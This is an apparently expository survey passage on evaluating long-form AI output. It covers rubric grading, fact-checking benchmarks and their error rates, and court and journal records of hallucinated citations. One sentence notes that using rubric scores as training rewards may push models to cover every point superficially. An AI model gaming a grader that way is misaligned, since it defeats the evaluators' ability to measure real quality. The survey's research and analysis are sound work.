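Adding detail to a rubric can help or hurt. *SoK* cites work in which models elaborated on human rubrics and agreement fell. Farrow and colleagues found that detail helps when it gives the grader a fact to check. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, they compared a general rubric with two kinds of model-written rubric. The most specific kind separated the pairs best. When they removed its criteria about specific facts, the share of the hardest pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. The model that wrote these rubrics had seen reference material about the correct answers, which it wouldn't have for a new question.

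### When there is nothing to run

A compiler or test suite cannot check a legal opinion or advice to a patient. The usual alternatives to a rubric, a single overall mark and a comparison between answers, leave the grader to decide what matters each time. With a rubric, experts decide this once for any number of answers, and whoever is responsible for an answer can see which requirement it failed. A good rubric can also make up for a weaker grader. In the experiment with 490 pairs, the three grading models' results differed considerably with the general rubric but became more alike as the rubrics became more specific.

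The main objection to rubrics is that they reward what is easy to list. Rubric writers can easily require a legal memo to mention the deadline for filing a claim, but it is much harder for them to describe in advance the argument most likely to persuade a particular judge. A memo that briefly covers every expected point could then outscore one that concentrates on the issue that will decide the case. The results from *JudgmentBench* are consistent with this objection, and developers who use rubric scores as training rewards may encourage models to cover every point briefly.

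Defenders can reply that a criterion may itself call for judgement, for example by asking whether the memo puts its strongest argument first. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed more on HealthBench criteria with more evaluative wording, but the wording and length of criteria and answers together explained only about 1% of the variation. This suggests that criteria can be less mechanical than they often are, at least when experts do the grading. It is less clear that language models would apply such criteria well, since RuVerBench left out those that depended on taste.

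Experts can also improve a rubric by comparing a sample of answers without using it. If they prefer an answer that scored badly, they can look for what the criteria missed. This finds only faults that show up in the sample, and each comparison may take an hour, as in GDPval. *SoK* mentions an untested combination in which graders would compare each answer with fixed reference answers and give a reason for every criterion.

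## Benchmarks of fact-checking against sources

Checking each claim against outside evidence can catch errors that a rubric misses, as Farrow and colleagues found with medical answers. The usual method comes from two projects. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. SAFE, released in 2024 by a team led by Google DeepMind, checks statements against Google Search results instead.

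### From a text to a score

Suppose an agent writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and disliked piano lessons. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and won the chemistry prize ten years later." A checker works through the text in five steps.

| Step | Result in the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into single claims | Four claims, one of them "won the chemistry prize ten years later" | The split drops a qualifier such as "probably" |
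| Make each claim understandable alone | "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" | "She" becomes the wrong person |
| Retrieve passages | An encyclopedia entry on Marie Curie | The search returns her daughter Irène, who won the chemistry prize in 1935 |
| Judge each claim | Two supported, one contradicted (the prize came in 1911), one not found (the piano lessons) | The judge mistakes a passage on the same subject for support |
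| Combine the verdicts | Two of four claims supported, a score of 0.5 | A trivial error counts as much as a serious one |

The score, which is the share of claims that the source supports, depends on how the checker splits the text. A text with two supported claims out of four scores 0.5. One of its unsupported claims might be that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry ten years after the physics prize. The checker could split this into the claim that she won the chemistry prize, which is true, and the claim that she won it ten years after the physics prize, which is false. Three of five claims would then be supported, and the same text would score 0.6. Judging whole sentences avoids this problem but is crude, because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues found such a mix in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

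Some statements, such as opinions and recommendations, can't be checked against a source. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark that compares claims in peer reviews with the reviewed manuscripts, separates these from statements about what a manuscript contains.

A claim can also lose its meaning when the checker takes it out of the text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film. SAFE therefore rewrites each claim before searching.

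A checker can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is outside the source it searches. FActScore's automatic checker did this with a claim about the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, which came from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, one of the film's actors. The checker looked only at Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't name the director. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of them and SAFE on 84%. Their own checker reached 89% by trying Wikipedia first and running one Google search for each remaining claim. SAFE ran five searches per claim and took 28 minutes per response, but many results were duplicates or fragments without enough context.

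A model that judges answers without retrieving sources can rely only on its memory, which is a particular problem when it grades its own answers. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated 81% of its own answers to one set of questions as correct without searching. With search results, it rated 64% as correct, which was close to its score against the reference answers.

Projects also differ in how many verdicts they allow. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which checks citations in scientific papers, uses six grades that distinguish, for example, a source on an unrelated topic, a source that discusses the point but gives a different figure, and a source that states the opposite. Finer grades tell an author more about what to fix, but checkers and people agree on them less often. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, sorts claims into four categories, and its verdict exactly matched that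 of two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. Often the tool and the annotators both marked a claim as lacking proper support but labeled the fault differently.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that sources support. If a checker finds ten claims and sources support seven, precision is 0.7. FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing one easily supported sentence.

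SAFE's makers added a measure of quantity. They choose how many supported claims a reader would want and define recall as the share of that number the answer provides, up to a maximum of 1. If the reader wants 20, recall is 7/20, or 0.35, and the combined score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.7\times 0.35}{0.7+0.35}=0.47$$

If seven supported claims were enough, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 0.82. F1 therefore depends heavily on how many supported claims the evaluator chooses to require. Recall here also counts any supported claim, so twenty true facts about Curie's schooling would earn a perfect score even if the answer didn't mention radium.

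Asking for a longer answer usually raises recall and lowers precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model had already used the facts it could state most reliably.

Vague answers also have high precision. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to a financial report but useless to someone who asked why revenue fell. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, in which language-model judges disqualify such answers.

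A related benchmark, FACTS Multimodal, consists of questions about images and tests coverage more directly. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer must cover them without contradicting anything known (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). One answer about a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature, though it would probably have satisfied a user who wanted to know what the mural looked like. This is a harsh standard, and the best model met it on only 46.9% of the questions.

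### Where the checker looks

The same verdict, "not found", has a different meaning in each of three settings.

| Setting | Example | What "not found" shows if the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| A document supplied with the request | FACTS Grounding | The answer goes beyond the document |
| A fixed collection or knowledge graph | FActScore, with Wikipedia | The collection lacks the fact, which may still be true |
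| The open web | SAFE | The search failed, or nobody has published the fact |

When a benchmark supplies the source document, the judge can read all the evidence, so it can fail a claim simply because the document lacks the fact. A fixed collection of documents makes results easy to repeat, and its owner can exclude unreliable sources. The open web covers far more, but search results change from day to day, and some pages are wrong.

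*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, instructs its judge not to count a cited page's failure to load as a contradiction. Otherwise a report could lose marks because a publisher's server was down.

### Matching a claim to a record

To look up a claim in a knowledge graph, a checker first has to turn it into a relation between two things. For "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it finds the entry for Marie Curie, selects the relation "place of birth" and compares the stored value with Warsaw. If the text only says "Curie", the checker might find the entry for her husband Pierre or their daughter Irène instead. If the text says she "came from" Warsaw, the relation could be place of birth or place of residence.

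Two values can also match without being identical. "Born in Poland" fits the record only if the checker follows another link from Warsaw to Poland, and a historian might object that Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Curie was born there in 1867. Numbers need a tolerance, as in FACTS Parametric, where models answer from memory and the reference key for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene accepts anything from 203 to 206 °C.

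The Curies received the Davy Medal in 1903. If a knowledge graph lists Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes but not this medal, the claim that she received it could still be true, because the graph may be incomplete. Treating missing facts as unknown is called the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption treats them as false and suits databases that are complete by design, such as an airline's booking system. If that system has no reservation for a passenger, the passenger has no seat, even if an agent reported booking one.

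An incomplete graph can still contradict some claims. A person has only one place of birth, so if the graph correctly lists Warsaw, a claim that the person was born in Kraków is false. But a person can win any number of awards, so a list of two doesn't rule out a third.

A reference key can also contain errors because its source data is incomplete. FACTS Search includes questions built from Google's knowledge graph, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The graph gives the right answer only if it contains all his early films. Three people therefore checked each answer with a web search, and the benchmark includes only those answers that all three accepted.

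### How often checkers are right

In FACTS Grounding, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the document. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions of the judge models' instructions on about 400 human-labelled answers. About 85% were grounded, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 85% of the time. With its best instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 87% of the time, but it accepted 56% of the ungrounded answers. GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of the ungrounded answers, depending on the instructions, and with the instructions that produced the 18% rate, it also rejected 39% of the grounded answers.

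The 2025 update replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table gives false acceptance rates (α) and false rejection rates (β) for these judges and for checkers from two newer benchmarks, all calculated from published scores.

| Checker | What it judged | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (FACTS Grounding) | Whole answers against a document | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (FACTS Grounding) | Whole answers against a document | 32% | 27% |
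| GPT-5.4-mini (Leung and colleagues) | Claims against the cited page | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (Leung and colleagues) | Claims against the cited page | 2% | 47% |
| SAFE (Huang and colleagues) | Sentences from research reports against the web | 20% | 59% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 (Huang and colleagues) | Sentences from research reports against the web | 23% | 12% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same benchmark are comparable. The judges' error rates on FACTS are high enough to distort its leaderboard. If we average the two judges, a model whose answers were all grounded would score 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score 42%. Actual scores ran from 29% to 74%. Scores can fall below 42% because the benchmark also fails answers that don't address the request, and because weaker models may make errors that are easier to spot.

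Medical citations were an early test of claim-by-claim checking. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automatic checker called SourceCheckup on 58,000 pairs of medical statements and cited sources, taken from the answers of models that are now old. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 did the checking and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, so the checker's mistakes are unlikely to explain most of these failures.

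Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a harder test for checkers. They started from a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" and cited a working link to a calculus textbook, which defines it as an infinite sum. Across the 624 pairs of claim and citation, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim. Because 98.4% of the links opened, a program that only tests links would have flagged almost none of the pairs.

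Eight language models then judged the pairs. Their F1 scores on factual support did not differ significantly, and some cheap models did about as well as expensive ones. But models with similar F1 scores made opposite kinds of errors, as the table shows for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Because so few claims in this test had support, about 43% of the claims that GPT-5.4-mini passed were unsupported, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, GPT-OSS-120B also rejected almost half of the good citations.

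Checking a claim against one cited page is easier than checking it against everything published on the subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on the harder task, using 621 sentences from research reports in five fields, including public health and environmental engineering. SAFE was right on 55.9% of the sentences and three similar checkers scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, while accepting every sentence would have scored about 60%. These checkers were built for simple facts that one line of a search result can confirm or refute. Support for a research claim is often scattered through a paper, and the checkers tended to call a claim unsupported when they couldn't find its support in a fragment.

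The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was right on 83.4% of the sentences with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after results from earlier runs of the same checker contradicted them.

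### Mistakes in the labels

Those revisions were necessary because the experts' first labels were poor. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, generated reports on research questions the specialists had proposed, and hid claims with known answers among the ones to check. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims.

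The specialists then reviewed the checkers' verdicts and evidence, and changed a label only where the checker had the better case. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, they were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. They seem to have weighed the evidence, although deferring to a good checker could have produced a similar figure. In the researchers' breakdown, the specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the claims, kept a right answer against a wrong checker on 13.3%, and gave up a right answer on 2.8%.

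Older labels have similar problems. SAFE agreed with the human labels from FActScore on 72% of about 16,000 facts. SAFE's developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Part of the reason is that FActScore's annotators had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Some of the human labels therefore correctly recorded whether Wikipedia supported a claim but were wrong about whether the claim was true.

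Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, the annotators had inferred an error because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact. For example, a biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned it. Such an omission is reasonable evidence about a film role, though weaker than a contradiction. Three were annotation errors. One concerned the writer Zamfir Arbore, whose job at a newspaper appeared on the newspaper's page but not on his own.

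Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, it scored 84.6% accuracy against the published labels. Accuracy rose to 94.7% when the team re-examined the disagreements and stopped counting those caused by faulty or ambiguous labels as errors. Reviewing just the disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label are both wrong. The true accuracy is probably between the two figures.

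Labels can also go out of date. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a checker at the job site Indeed that compares generated text with job advertisements and CVs. Having the checker list and check each claim, instead of giving one overall verdict, raised its accuracy on attributed facts from 80.5% to 88.1%. But its measured accuracy on job details fell from 95.6% to 82.1%, because the new checks were stricter than the old labels. A later review confirmed that 67 labels across the system were outdated.

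Many benchmark makers now have language models draft the labels, which saves time but can hide mistakes the models share. For most of *Peerify*, two models label each claim and a person decides only where they disagree, so nobody notices when both make the same mistake. The team labelled 300 claims by hand to check for these shared mistakes. In the study by Leung and colleagues, six models voted and a person reviewed every decision. Reviewing every decision is safer, but a reviewer who sees a unanimous vote may be reluctant to overrule it.

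### Support and truth

Even a perfect checker with perfect labels would establish only that a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues accept this limit and define a fact's correctness relative to a source that readers trust, because sources often conflict and no checker has direct access to the truth. Huang and colleagues object that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that a reader of a research report wants to know what the evidence as a whole shows. Both views seem right for different uses. A lawyer summarising a contract needs to check claims against that contract, while a patient reading about a treatment needs to know what the overall evidence shows.

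*CompareDR* gives one verdict based only on the source that the report cites and another based on all the evidence. If a report gives the right date for Curie's chemistry prize but cites a page about her husband's death, the fact passes and the citation fails. Finding a better source does not allow the judge to pass the original citation.

The evaluation probes that NIST described in May 2026 add two tests of the citation itself. NIST built an open-source research agent as a test bed. The agent receives a question and a set of documents selected by people, rates every section of every document for relevance, and writes a report with citations. Language-model judges then check each citation for faithfulness (whether the source supports the claim), completeness (whether the text conveys the source's full message) and sufficiency (whether the source is strong enough evidence). These are NIST's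 names for the three questions in the heat-pump example. A report that recommends a national policy based on one small survey would fail the sufficiency test.

The software stores each verdict and the reason for it in an audit trail next to the report, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to a passage. The probes can run while the agent works, so that it can correct itself, or after it has finished. NIST describes the work as early research and is asking for comments. Sufficiency will probably be the hardest to judge consistently, because how much evidence a claim needs depends on the field and on what happens if the claim is wrong.

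### Clinical guidelines as a source

Professionals have written down what counts as good evidence for some decisions. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) used clinical guidelines to check an agent's diagnoses of three abdominal diseases. The agent worked from real hospital records and ordered examinations one at a time before naming a disease.

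Their method, GLEAN, retrieves guidelines for the disease the agent named. After each step, a language-model judge gives a probability s that the step fits the guideline. GLEAN converts each probability to log odds, so that 0.5 counts as zero, and adds them up, halving the weight for each step further back:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.5^{\,T-t}\,\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline (s = 0.8), the physical examination fits it poorly (0.4) and the scan fits it well (0.9). Then S = 0.35 − 0.20 + 2.20 = 2.34. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes, turns S into a probability that the diagnosis is right. If that probability is too uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline and also checks how well the same steps fit competing diseases, because fever and abdominal pain fit several guidelines at once.

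One test measured how often GLEAN scored a correct diagnosis higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. With one guideline and a small model, the result was 63% when the guideline was blank, 76% with a short abstract and 86% with the full text, so the judge was evidently using the guideline's details. With three guidelines and a larger model, the result was 94%. When the agent made 16 attempts at each case and GLEAN chose the best, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%.

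Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs and rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. One benefit they mentioned was that the scores showed them where to look. These opinions don't show whether clinicians who use the scores catch more errors. The evidence also covers only three diseases. Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines may be flawed or out of date, in which case GLEAN would give a low score to an agent that departed from the guideline for a good reason.

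### What single claims leave out

The Curie example contains a misleading statement that none of the five steps would catch. The claim that she shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband passes because it is true. But half of the prize went to Henri Becquerel, and a reader would naturally conclude that the Curies were the only winners. The checker never tests that false conclusion because the text doesn't state it.

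Min and colleagues illustrate omission with a short biography of Mary I of England, which correctly says that she was excluded from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she was restored to it and became queen. NIST's completeness probe would detect when a report leaves out information from a source it cites, but it would miss an important study that the report never cites.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the heat-pump report for the school district contained the sentence "Gas prices rose by a third last year, so the heat pumps will pay for themselves within eight years." A checker would probably look up the price rise and compare the eight years with the script's result. Both could be right, but last year's price rise is weak evidence of what prices will be over the next eight years. Because the split drops the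 word "so", no verdict covers this inference. The checker could add a separate claim that the first fact supports the second, but it is unlikely to find a source that settles this, so the judge would have to assess the argument itself.

Huang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by keeping sentences whole and giving the checker the full report. This preserves inferences within a single sentence, but not those that run through several pages. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading models the same questions every day. Its paper *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to assess qualities of the answers including accuracy, consistency, whether they convey uncertainty, and whether they give balanced information on questions that matter to voters.

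## Field records of false citations and unreliable sources

Researchers planted many of the errors in those benchmarks. Courts and journals have records of false citations that people submitted in earnest, which show what can get past lawyers, reviewers and editors.

### Invented cases in court

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began a database of court decisions about material that AI had invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

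*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the database is a poor guide to which countries have the most cases. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October 2026, but it counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

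The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York in June 2023. A man had sued the airline over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss his claim. His lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal research service, so they used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that supported his case. Their brief cited at least six that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned these citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which cited more nonexistent decisions.

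Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they kept defending the citations after others had questioned them. The copies of the opinions were worthless as evidence because they came from the same source as the citations. A search of a court register would have shown that the opinions did not exist.

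In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Masnick describes a Nevada case in which lawyers for a campaign group corrected a brief that cited invented cases, but the corrected brief contained more of them.

The number of cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But some cases reach the database late, so the recent figures will probably rise. The database listed only 1,455 cases in mid-May. If courts decided the second-quarter cases at a steady pace, about 1,600 of the 2,334 cases had been decided by then.

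In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) were less optimistic. They had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked the citations. GPT-3.5 invented or misnamed about 25% of its citations, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o 1.2%, and GPT-5.1 6.6%. The newest of these models dates from late 2025, so this result doesn't rule out Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

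It can also be unclear whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two invented cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker nevertheless included the case among 48 documented AI incidents.

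### Invented references in research papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of these papers citing a nonexistent work rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

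The audit used the identifiers that PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, assigns to its entries. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes how software compared each reference with the record for its identifier and, if they didn't match, searched four databases for the work. The software counted a real paper with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error, and a reference it could not find anywhere as fabricated. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

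Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of hallucinated references without classifying each one. Some real references match no database entry, perhaps because of a printing error or an obscure source, so the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before language models were common and counted only the later increase. For example, if 1.5% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.9% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI.

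They applied this method to 111 million references in four collections of papers. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, 0.39% on the preprint site arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which is popular in law and the social sciences. They estimated that the four collections had 146,932 invented references in total for 2025.

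Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in just over three years. The Lancet audit covered only part of that collection and skipped about 28 million references without an identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many invented references were probably among those skipped. The Lancet researchers estimated how many of their findings were correct, but not how many invented references they had missed, so their count is a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate depends on the assumption that nothing except AI made references harder to match.

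Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

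### Why these counts are not error rates

These records show that false citations reach courts and journals, and what kinds occur. Charlotin's database can't show how often AI produces them, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026 would be 0.04% of a million such filings, but almost 4% of ten thousand. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

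The records can't show which tools are safest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. Chatbots may be less reliable than specialised legal tools, or they may just have more users.

The scholarly audits do have a denominator because they covered every reference of a certain kind in a collection, so researchers can use them to estimate what share of published references is invented. The audits can't provide an error rate for AI, because they don't record which references a model suggested or how many false ones authors removed before submission.

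### Four questions about a citation

The database entry for *Mata* lists invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real court filings into five kinds, which fit under four questions.

| Question | Error in a real filing | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited item exist? | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" is not a real case | A lookup in a court register, or a DOI lookup for a paper |
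| Are its details right? | The citation number given for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A comparison with the register's record |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | A quotation does not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | A text search of the full opinion |
| Does it support the claim? | A brief cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about defamation that the opinion never discusses | Judgement |

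A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication. A program can look up a DOI quickly, but it also has to compare the title, because a false reference may carry another paper's DOI. Software package lookups have the same weakness.

If a lookup finds the right item, the first question is settled. If it finds nothing, the register may be incomplete. In a test by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more generally that the coverage of the reference database determines the reported rate of false legal citations. This is less of a problem in Canada, where a free database holds nearly all court decisions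 since 2001.

Reference checkers for research papers also raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Faulty references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
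| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker would produce more false alarms than an editor could handle. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references and 27 are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. At the error rates in the table, RefChecker would flag 26 of the invented references and about 5,000 sound ones. These error rates are rough because the test used only three documents, but a tool would need far fewer false alarms before a journal could use it to reject papers automatically.

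Checking a reference's details is mostly mechanical once the program has found the right record. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. A checker that compares only titles would accept this reference, while one that compares every field would catch the error but might also reject a real reference with an abbreviated name. People also make citation errors. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten in briefs written before ChatGPT existed.

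Page numbers are harder to check. Lawyers cite the exact page that supports a point, but free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers in the test, even with search tools.

A text search can show whether a source contains a quotation, but not whose view the words express. Even the first check requires the full text and a program that allows for scanning errors and marked omissions. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court wrote that the company behind the virtual world Second Life had announced it would recognise users' intellectual property. Although the opinion contained the words, a legal research tool from Westlaw was wrong to report that the court itself had recognised those rights.

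Answering the last question therefore requires a reader who understands the source, either a person or a language-model judge with the error rates described in the previous section. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the answer may also depend on exceptions and which rule takes priority.

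### Research tools that retrieve real cases

The Westlaw example comes from the best-known study of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues. It tested three products that search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The products' makers had claimed that this method largely prevented invented material.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts, recent changes in the law, simple facts about cases, and false premises. The researchers put the questions to the tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A second person graded a sample of the answers and agreed with the first grader on 85.4% of them.

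An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on more than one in six. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks, because 62% of its answers were incomplete and nearly half of the complete ones were hallucinations.

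Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the lost money, but the Supreme Court had decided the opposite. Such a citation passes a check that the case exists and that its details are correct.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates newer products from both companies, Protégé and CoCounsel. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that legal and general AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on research questions, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But beSpacific, which summarises the LLRX article, reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

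In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight experimental systems on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The system that combined GPT-5 with a simple keyword search made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half of their answers. The GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer on data protection, which gave each answer many chances to fail, but only 1.5% of those claims lacked support. All the models were old by the time the study appeared. The study's separate count of answers that contradict the law is hard to interpret because, for some systems, it exceeds the count of all unsupported answers, which should include them.

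### Faults in the source

A citation can pass all four checks and still mislead because something is wrong with the source. Court decisions, for example, go out of date. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* instead of *Casey*. *Reynolds* is a real decision that describes *Casey*, and no court had overturned it, so a program that looks for overruled cases would have found nothing wrong with the citation. CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so its users need another source for that.

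Retraction is easier to check, because PubMed marks retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* discusses one such paper, a case report in *The Lancet* about codeine use and breastfeeding. The report exists, and an agent could cite its details correctly and quote it word for word, so only a check of its current status would reveal the retraction.

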